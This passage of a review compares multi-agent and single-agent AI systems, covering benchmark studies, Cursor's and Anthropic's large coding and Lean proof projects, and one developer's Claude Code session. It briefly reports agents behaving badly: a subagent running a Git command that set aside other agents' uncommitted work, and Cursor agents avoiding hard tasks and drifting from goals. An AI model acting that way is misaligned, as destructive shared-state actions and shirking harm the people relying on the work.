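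The single agent and the multi-agent system must get equal computing because several agents usually make several times as many model calls as one, and a single agent allowed that many calls might also do better. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore compares a multi-agent system with the best single agent on the same total budget. But two systems can use the same number of tokens and still differ in time, money or tool calls. *PACE* handles this by counting a win for the team only if the single agent used at least as much of the chosen resource, and by letting a single agent rule out a gain only if it used no more than the team.

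### Six benchmarks and five arrangements

The largest comparison is by Kim and colleagues, first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They tested five designs: a single agent, three independent agents with no cross-checking, an orchestrator with three subagents, three peers that debate, and a hybrid of the last two. They ran these with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. This made 260 configurations instead of 270 because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.

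| Benchmark | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Relative change, orchestrator | Relative change, independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
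| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The headline range, from +80.8% to −70.0%, mixes two arrangements, since the −70.0% comes from independent agents with no orchestrator. The change averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and multi-agent arrangements. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench figures are rough because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

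The budgets were probably less equal than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning tokens and the maximum number of steps, but their settings allow a single agent ten steps and an orchestrated system up to 45 (five rounds in which three subagents take three steps each). Single agents took 7.2 turns on average. Orchestrated systems took 27.7 and had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. By PACE's rule, this makes the orchestrated systems' losses more convincing than their gains. Some of their improvement in financial analysis may come from extra computing.

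### What makes a task divisible

In one PlanCraft task, the agent has to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had much to do. In financial analysis, by contrast, one subagent can read news and regulatory decisions while others study company filings and operations, and none has to wait for the others.

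Kim and colleagues conclude that the contrast between financial analysis and PlanCraft comes from how much each step depends on earlier ones. Difficulty does not explain it, because the two benchmarks have almost the same complexity scores (0.407 and 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1).

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a run as a graph of steps. An earlier step is linked to a later one if removing the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action noticeably worse. A bridge is a link whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected parts. When an agent researches five suppliers, the work on each supplier may connect to the rest of the run only through its conclusion, so a subagent can do that work and send back a short report. A debugging run may have no bridge.

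Yuan and colleagues built a system called SAIGE, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge and lets agents fetch earlier results when they need them. They compared it with a single agent and three existing multi-agent methods, all running in Codex. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
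| NL2Repo (writing a software library) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The results on everyday tasks strongly favor delegation at a nearly equal token budget. SAIGE scored 18 points higher than the single agent while reading 185 million tokens instead of 189 million and writing 3 million instead of 2 million. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it gained 12 points. SAIGE's parent agent waits while its subagent works, so the gain can't come from working in parallel.

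An orchestrator has to predict, before the work is done, which steps will need each other's results. If it predicts wrong, it assigns dependent steps to separate subagents.

### The 45% threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression that predicts success rates from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting. A version that uses only ability, tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the other variables add very little.

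Kim and colleagues calculate the threshold, the point where the predicted benefit of more agents falls to zero, as a ratio of two coefficients. The first is the basic effect of adding agents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.487). The second measures how much the benefit shrinks as the single agent improves. It is significant before correction (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for testing 19 coefficients (p = 0.084) or adjusting for similar results within a benchmark (p = 0.105). They call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but a different term passes both checks, and it shows only that all systems tend to do better on tasks where a single agent does well.

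The raw results give the idea some support. On SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, seven pairings of model and benchmark had a single-agent score of 45% or more, and all seven did worse with an orchestrator. Of the nine pairings below 45%, five did better. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because an unusually high score on 20 tasks tends to be followed by a lower one. A strong single agent plausibly leaves less room for improvement, but 45% is not a reliable cut-off.

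The regression also correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best on web research. An orchestrator raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%.

### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The most quoted figures from this paper are that errors multiply 17.2 times with independent agents and 4.4 times with an orchestrator. These are not ratios of failure rates, though they are easy to misread that way.

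The paper defines a task-level amplification factor as the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and reports values of about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, independent agents 63.0% and orchestrated systems 53.7%, which gives ratios of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for orchestrated systems. A team that failed every task would have a ratio of 1.87, so independent agents can't have failed 17 times as often as a single agent.

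Kim and colleagues describe the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in execution traces. This description is hard to interpret, because independent agents took only 58% more turns than a single agent, while orchestrated systems took 285% more. Each arrangement has one value for all six benchmarks, and on its own the factor did not help to predict success (p = 0.658). Its agreement with Banu's bound is therefore weak support for the bound.

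Kim and colleagues also classified the errors in their traces. Single agents failed to use information established earlier at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for orchestrated systems. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, had a rate of 1.8% with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid system. In these runs, an orchestrator seems to have prevented more loss of context than it caused.

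### One long prompt against a fixed graph

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of guiding an agent through customer-service procedures. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the whole procedure in its instructions. In the other, the framework LangGraph stored the procedure as a graph and gave the same model only the instructions for the current step. An extra model call chose the path wherever the procedure branched. Another copy of Claude Sonnet played the customer. Each setup handled 200 conversations per procedure.

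| Procedure | Failed, whole procedure in prompt | Failed, LangGraph | Tokens per conversation, prompt | Tokens per conversation, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps) | 11.5% | 24.0% | 27,687 | 17,645 |
| Zoom support (14 steps) | 0.5% | 9.0% | 21,429 | 12,517 |
| Insurance claims (55 steps) | 5.0% | 17.0% | 68,132 | 42,876 |

Claude Sonnet also rated the conversations on five qualities, including accuracy and consistency, and the long prompt scored higher in all 15 comparisons. When GPT-4.1 rated the same conversations, the long prompt was significantly better in 11 comparisons and LangGraph in none. The long prompt's large advantage in how natural the conversations sounded almost disappeared in GPT-4.1's ratings, so Claude may have favoured its own unconstrained style.

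LangGraph's orchestrator is a fixed graph, so the result applies to pipelines more than to the delegation that Claude Code and Codex use, but some of the failures resemble those seen in delegation. Within a step, the model had no access to the rest of the procedure, and in one travel conversation it asked the same question three times before offering any options. In insurance, choosing the wrong type of claim at the start led to the wrong questions and then a wrong decision about coverage.

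The long prompt also used 57% to 71% more tokens than the graph, though it required fewer model calls, so the graph might do better with an equal number of tokens. The word "obsoletes" is too strong in any case, because even the 55-step procedure fits easily into one context.

### Equal budgets on questions and proofs

Tran and Kiela tested their information argument on questions that require several linked facts. Using four models from 2025, they gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same cap on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the multi-agent designs 33.3% to 38.8%. The design closest to an orchestrator with subagents, in which a planner proposes separate subtasks for parallel workers, scored 36.9% with 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 tokens, it scored 39.9% and the single agent scored 42.6%.

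The single agent did worse in two situations. Most of the teams outperformed it with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. A team working in sequence also outperformed it after the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, which fits the earlier argument about poorly used context.

Some of the team's losses were integration failures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong. For 23 of these, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

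Across nine studies, *PACE* similarly found that multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single agents that could answer repeatedly or had a matched budget. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one attempt by a single agent, 53 showed no advantage over repeated attempts. In several of these studies, agents debated one short question, which leaves little to delegate. Those studies are stronger evidence against using debate in place of more attempts than against dividing a large project.

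On larger tasks, the results vary. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where models write programs together with proofs that they are correct, splitting the work into subgoals did better than a sequential agent with Gemini 3 but worse with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) favours subagents for machine-learning experiments on a fixed budget, calling them stable and efficient. But the subagents often got stuck adjusting one setting at a time, while agents that discussed their plans as peers first could change several related parts together.

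### Results on the newest models

Lyu and colleagues provide the best evidence on current products. Their main comparison tested Codex working alone against Codex free to start subagents, on 30 randomly chosen tasks per benchmark, scored by the share of hidden tests passed. They repeated part of it with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, on ten tasks per benchmark. One benchmark, ProgramBench, consists of tasks like the Lua one, in which the agent rebuilds a program and can run the original for comparison.

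| Model and benchmark | Single agent | With subagents | Cost compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, ProgramBench | 90.7% | 95.5% | 3.1 times |

These gains are small and uncertain. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and a single task accounts for more than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol. With Opus 5.5 on NL2Repo, subagents lowered the score from 94.4% to 90.5%. The drop came from the one library whose helper code was missing.

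At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the system with subagents. This comparison is a little unfair to delegation, because it is based on what each run had produced by the time it had spent a given amount. After spending $3 on ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 67.6% of tests when working alone, but none when using subagents, because it had not yet assembled a working program. An orchestrator told it had only $3 would presumably have organised the work differently.

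On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of the advantage with earlier models seems to have come from extra checking. Lyu and colleagues gave a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent a one-sentence instruction to explore the original program before writing anything. Its score rose by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, whereas subagents nearly quadrupled the cost. Newer single agents work longer before they stop, so subagents have less to add.

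Delegation did better than a single agent in some very long runs. When the task was to rebuild a program that displays differences between files, the system with subagents finished clearly ahead at equal cost with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The single agent had put nearly all its code into one file and kept reworking it. Clearing the single agent's context every three hours closed most of the gap with GPT-6.1 Sol, so a fresh context explains much of the benefit for that model. Clearing the context did not close most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the subagents' better-organised code is a likelier explanation.

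In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that serves a large language model to many users, and scored the software by simulated income. When subagents were optional, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started any. When at least five subagent tasks were required, Opus's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 per GPU-hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Both runs with subagents cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as working alone.

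Judging from the logs, how each agent divided the work seems to have mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol assigned its 18 subagents small improvements to the existing server, which it had replaced within an hour when working alone. It ran every GPU experiment itself and completed 8 full-length tests, compared with 21 when working alone. Opus started six subagents and gave each of those working on speed a GPU, so they could test their own changes.

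However, each result comes from a single run, and runs varied widely. At a lower reasoning setting, Opus working alone earned $11.07 and cost less than the version with subagents. GPT-6.1 Sol's four other solo runs, also at lower settings, earned between $1.55 and $6.29. The logs show convincingly how dividing work badly can hold a project back, but the income figures are weak evidence of how much subagents usually help or hurt.

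### Where to put the stronger model

A developer with a limited budget might use a strong model for the orchestrator and cheaper ones for the subagents, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues tried both arrangements on web research, pairing a strong and a weak model from the same company.

| Company | Strong orchestrator, weak subagents | Weak orchestrator, strong subagents | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|
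| OpenAI | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Google | 18% | 23% | 37% |

Strong subagents mattered slightly more in all three, but the differences are only two to five tasks in 100. The paper is also inconsistent about the Anthropic team with both roles strong. Elsewhere it gives that team a score of 32%, which would put it below the mixed teams.

Lyu and colleagues also found that weaker subagents lowered performance. When GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna instead of to copies of itself, its score fell from 70.6% to 65.3% on NL2Repo and from 77.4% to 74.0% on ProgramBench. On both benchmarks, Sol scored higher and cost less working alone than when it delegated to Luna.

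Other experiments suggest that the orchestrator affects performance more than the subagents do. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 on GAIA with subagents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, respectively. Subagent size mattered only when the orchestrator did not reason before acting. *OptAgent* (2026) tested 25 pairings of orchestrators and subagents on building management and found that accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator.

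Whether it helps more to use a better orchestrator or better subagents probably depends on which of them does the hard part of the work. On NL2Repo, subagents write much of the code that the tests examine, so a weaker subagent lowers the score directly. If the subtasks are easy and the main difficulty is choosing them, a better orchestrator should help more.

Some models may be too weak to orchestrate. *The Harness Effect* (2026) scored how reliably models delegate to subagents they start themselves. Palmyra X6 scored 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.85, but the smaller, faster models scored 0.42 to 0.45. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, weak models often did better with an orchestrator, but those experiments fixed the number of subagents in advance, which left the orchestrator less to decide.

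### What an equal budget leaves out

Comparing systems at equal budgets can put delegation at a disadvantage, because people often delegate in order to spend more at once. On NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents had passed 47.2% of tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9% alone. A user in a hurry might pay four times as much for that. *Argus* (2026), a research system in which one agent directs others that search the web, gained 5.5 points across eight benchmarks with one searcher and 12.7 with eight. This shows that a system can turn extra spending into better answers, which matters when estimating what a well-funded user could achieve, but it does not show that eight searchers use tokens better than one agent would.

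A score gap also does not show which failure caused it. The orchestrated teams' losses on PlanCraft could come from pointless subtasks, from facts lost between agents, or from giving each subagent only three steps per round. Comparisons between whole products, such as AppSci-Bench's own setup and Claude Code, are even harder to interpret because the products differ in more than delegation.

In their long runs, Lyu and colleagues told the orchestrator to split the program into modules and have each one tested separately. To check whether this advice explained the orchestrator's lead, they gave a single agent the same advice but no subagents. On the file-comparison program, the advice accounted for at most a quarter of the lead after four hours.

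## Developers' accounts of systems in use

Most of the experiments so far ran a few agents for a few hours. Some companies have let hundreds of agents work on one program or one proof for days or weeks, and their developers have described what went wrong. These projects are large enough to help judge how much a system could complete on its own. But the developers choose which projects to write about, and they seldom count failures.

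### Reading tasks and writing tasks

In June 2025, two companies gave seemingly opposite advice about splitting work among agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described an orchestrator whose subagents search for information in parallel. Vague briefs had led subagents to repeat each other's searches, and clearer briefs were part of the fix. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, warned in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that subagents make unstated decisions that conflict with each other.

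Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, made the same case in a session that September, described in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Yan's example was a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player taps to keep a bird flying between pipes. If the work were split, an agent programming the bird would have to decide how far each tap lifts it, and an agent programming the pipes would have to decide how wide the gaps are. Neither would probably report its choice, but the wrong combination would make the game unplayable.

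LangChain, which develops agent frameworks, compared the two posts and found less disagreement than their titles suggest. According to a summary on Plushcap, a site that tracks companies' blogs, both companies see managing context as the central problem and recognise that agents that mainly read are easier to run in parallel than agents that mainly write.

The difference between reading and writing tasks accounts for most of the dispute between Anthropic and Cognition, since Anthropic was building a search system and Cognition a coding agent. If two research subagents read the same article, the system wastes some tokens. If they reach opposite conclusions, the orchestrator has both reports and can look into the difference. Two coding subagents that make opposite choices build them into their files, and may not mention them in their reports. Still, the distinction doesn't predict results very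 well. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, an orchestrator helped greatly with financial analysis and hardly at all with web research, though both are mostly reading.

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic argues that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in simulations with several users. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

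By this account, subagents should be able to write code in parallel if an orchestrator can define each part's inputs and outputs. Two large coding projects from early 2026 show how hard that is without the right structure.

### Locks, planners and an integrator at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, first ran its agents without an orchestrator. Its developers thought the right way to divide a large project isn't obvious at the start, so they let agents decide what to do based on what the others were doing. Wilson Lin describes the results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

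All the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each one read the file, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock, which only one agent could hold at a time, was meant to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Some agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting for it, and twenty agents completed about as much work as two or three.

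Cursor then let agents read the shared record freely, but rejected an agent's update if the record had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but with no agent in charge, all of them still chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult tasks. Nobody had listed the hotel's cancellation page, but Cursor's agents could see the subtasks they dropped, and each left them to the others.

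Separating the roles solved most of the coordination problems. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, compares the arrangement to Claude Code's use of subagents.

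With this structure, agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin reports that hundreds of workers pushed their changes to the same branch "with minimal conflicts", but gives no count. Pairs of coding agents clashed far more in the controlled experiments, but they were deliberately assigned features that affected the same code, whereas a planner can choose tasks that don't overlap. Even if merge conflicts were rare, changes that merged cleanly could still fail together. A second run moved Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another over three weeks. Its changes passed early checks but still needed careful review.

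Cursor also removed an integrator agent that had been responsible for quality control and resolving conflicts. It created more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. On Silo-Bench's hardest tasks, teams similarly did worse when one agent collected all the data. Without an integrator, though, the workers have to do the merging, and each one knows mainly about its own task.

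Lin found GPT-5.2 to be a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI trained specifically for coding. Dividing up a program therefore seems to be a partly separate skill from writing one. Lin also concluded that prompts mattered more than either the model or the surrounding software. The controlled experiments don't support so strong a claim, since general advice about writing briefs had little effect in them. The difference may be due to Cursor having developed its prompts through long trial and error on one kind of project.

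Planners still did not resume when their tasks were complete, some agents ran for far too long, and the system needed periodic fresh starts because agents drifted from the goal. Plushcap's summary of *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later version that used thousands of agents under a root planner and had problems with synchronisation and computing resources.

### Sixteen agents and one kernel

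Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a project at Anthropic that had no orchestrator. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch over two weeks for just under $20,000. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. This one has about 100,000 lines and can build a working version of Linux for three processor families.

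Carlini's agents also used locks, with better results than Cursor's. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose another task. Giving each task its own lock probably helped, because an agent that lost a claim could start on other work instead of waiting. Scale doesn't explain the difference, since the number of agents was similar to Cursor's twenty.

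Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. At first, the test suite had many separate failures, and each agent could work on a different one. When the suite reached a 99% pass rate, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. The worst collision came at the next goal, compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents did no better than one.

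Carlini got them moving again with GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. The method has three steps:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler.
2. If the kernel works, the bug is not in the selected files. If it fails, at least one of them is involved.
3. Recompile some of the selected files with GCC and test again, to narrow down where the bug is.

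Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files, because GCC supplied a correct version of everything the agent was not working on. This method missed bugs in which two files each worked when the other was compiled with GCC but failed together, like the hotel's payment and reservation code. The agents needed another technique to find these pairs.

The agents also often wrote code for something the program could already do. Locks could not prevent this, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini ran tests automatically on every change and set stricter rules about what agents could submit.

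That helped, but new features and fixes still often broke what already worked when Carlini tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. These failures may be due more to the model's limits than to dividing the work, since single agents break existing features too. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first ones could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

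Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created several widely used compiler tools, looked at the code and was generally impressed.

### How a proof checker tests the parts

Carlini's agents used GCC as a nearly exact test for each part of a job that they could not otherwise have divided. Mathematicians can get a stricter test by formalising a proof, which means writing it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

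Suppose an orchestrator needs the fact that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. It writes this as a formal statement in Lean and gives it to one subagent to prove, while another subagent uses it in a larger argument. When the second subagent applies the fact to a number n, Lean requires a proof that n is greater than 1. If n might be 1, the subagent can't supply that proof, and Lean rejects the step. The hotel's code had no such check, so the payment code could misread a date without causing an error.

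Lean accepts a marked gap in place of a proof and tracks which results depend on gaps, so the second subagent doesn't have to wait for the first. An orchestrator can also check that the main theorem follows from the parts before any agent has proved them, which tests its division of the work. On most other projects, it would discover a bad division only at integration.

Gaps also make a dropped subtask visible, because the main theorem still depends on an unproved statement. A false statement can waste other agents' time while it remains unproved, but it can't enter the finished proof. In terms of the earlier calculations, Lean catches almost every error. It also avoids the usual problem of the work and the check failing for the same reason, because it compares the work with the formal statement instead of the brief.

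Lean will still accept a correct proof of the wrong result if the orchestrator misstates the main theorem or one of its definitions. A person has to read the theorem statement and definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

Lean also doesn't prevent duplicated work. Two agents can correctly prove the same fact under different names. This problem also occurs outside mathematics and in newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes guidance for when a coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it.

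Clear feedback seems to help agents benefit from each other's work. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found that agents sharing a directory could greatly outperform the same number working independently, but might do worse without a clear measure of progress.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, formalised twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

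Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that, even with Lean, the early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now at Anthropic, had designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it was split into. Any agent can split a statement or query the graph for unproved pieces that are ready to work on. Each statement and its proof have their own file, which compiles separately, so agents can work in parallel without editing the same files. A checker alone would not give agents a current record of the remaining work or keep their edits apart.

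Anthropic says that Claude worked largely autonomously, but a researcher also gave direction. The agents also had a detailed human-written proof to follow. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to formalise the theorem, says this was a 1995 exposition of the original argument rather than the modern proof that his own project follows.

In November, Martin and colleagues reported a second run with no researcher steering it and no Prove2Me. A lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, produced a complete proof in 28.7 hours. They used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. If all the agents worked throughout, a single agent would have needed more than three years to do the same amount of work in sequence, so delegation made the project practical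 even if it did not use tokens more efficiently.

The agents coordinated through general-purpose tools. Each had its own copy of the work under Git, and all of them shared a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. The database could process simultaneous updates from 1,000 agents, whereas Cursor's lock had handled them badly with only twenty. It probably also spared the lead from reading many reports, since even 200 words from each helper would have come to about 200,000 words.

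Martin and colleagues told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. They gave no other advice on how to organise the work. During the run, the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to continue.

The team started with 60 formal statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions they used, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 facts already proved in the first project. The lead did not have to invent the milestones, which were the most important interfaces, but it still had the large job of dividing up the work needed to get from one milestone to the next.

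The two runs give some evidence that better models need less specialised support. In the first run, agents lost track of the project before they had Prove2Me, while in the second they stayed organised without it. But the second team also had the milestones, the proved facts and a database that kept the same kind of record, so the newer model can't account for all of the improvement. The second proof was much shorter, which also has several possible explanations. Its length suggests that the first proof contained a lot of unnecessary material, some of which may have been duplicated.

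Martin and colleagues also report one failure rate, which is rare in these accounts. When agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed that limit. Like the framework bugs described earlier, these failures came from the infrastructure, and better delegation would not have prevented them.

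### The classification of finite simple groups

In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its engineers and mathematicians, turned the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The theorem lists every finite simple group, and these are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

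The work on the original proof was divided among many people, and only human readers checked it. Axiom's agents found places where the parts did not fit together. Most of these discrepancies were minor, including typographical errors, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses, but 34 were more serious. A dropped hypothesis is a condition that a result needs but its published statement omits, so a mathematician may apply the result where it doesn't hold. An orchestrator causes the same problem when it leaves a condition out of a subagent's brief.

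The human proof of the classification theorem was also missing a part. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but a gap remained until a 1,221-page work filled it in 2004, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026). If the proof had been written in Lean, anyone could have seen during those 21 years which unproved statement the theorem still depended on.

The most substantial error was in the published 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that one key step was false, and that Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a replacement, which required a new theorem. The Lean proof checker can reject a false step, but someone still has to find a replacement.

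Humans gave considerable direction throughout. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. The agents also started with a blueprint that drew on 139 papers and books and had 108 milestones. Huxiu credits Axiom's system with splitting the proof into those milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, but Cureton and colleagues write that "we gave the agents" the blueprint. Either way, the agents that wrote the proofs started with much of the work already divided.

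People also had more to check at the end than for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement needs only whole numbers and their powers. The classification's statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. Each needs a formal definition, and an error in one could make the formal statement differ from the theorem mathematicians mean.

Axiom soon took on a project that depends even more on integration. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, from November 2026, presents 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. It is meant to be one library that people and AI agents can reuse in other proofs. Duplicate definitions do more harm in such a library than in a single finished proof. Even if two definitions of the same object are both correct, a theorem about one does not apply to the other until someone proves that they match.

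### One session with four subagents

Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a single Claude Code session in which four subagents worked on parts of the same program. Results were arriving out of order and the session had become hard to follow, so Garg stopped and asked the orchestrator to criticise its own delegation.

Garg expected the main inefficiency to be subagents reading the same files. Two of the four did study the same area of the program, because the orchestrator had divided the work by task rather than by the knowledge each task required. But Garg was more surprised by what was added to the orchestrator's own context. When Garg agreed to its suggestion to check on the subagents, the tool returned one subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short status. A second check had the same result.

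The hand-off in this case passed on too much, whereas most of the failures described so far came from passing on too little. Once an orchestrator has read a subagent's transcript, it keeps that transcript in context for every later decision, including the failed attempts and intermediate reasoning that the subagent's separate context is supposed to isolate. Garg argues that keeping this material away from the orchestrator is the main benefit of subagents, ahead of saving time. Running them in parallel still saved time, as the three subagents with known running times took about 12 minutes, compared with about 25 in sequence.

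In one near miss, a subagent ran a Git command that temporarily set aside all uncommitted changes in the project while other subagents were still writing files there. Nothing broke, but the command could have removed their unfinished work. The command is sensible for an agent working alone, and this subagent may have had no reason to think that others were working in the same project.

In a later session, Garg found that subagents did not inherit the coding and design guidance active in the main conversation because the orchestrator hadn't passed it on. Garg dropped an initial idea to make the orchestrator list its planned subagents and wait for approval each time, since nothing suggested that bad plans were getting through. The new rule instead required the orchestrator to point each subagent to the relevant guidance file. This rule resembles the likely fix for AppSci-Bench's missing field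 name.

Garg's other rules were to start two to four subagents at a time, avoid fetching a transcript to answer a simple question, ban commands that affect the whole project while several agents are writing, and merge tasks that need the same files. Garg had not measured whether the rules helped and had tested them only with Claude Sonnet 5. The claim that status checks used more resources than duplicated reading also came from the orchestrator's own assessment, which Garg treats as a hypothesis.

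### What the successes leave out

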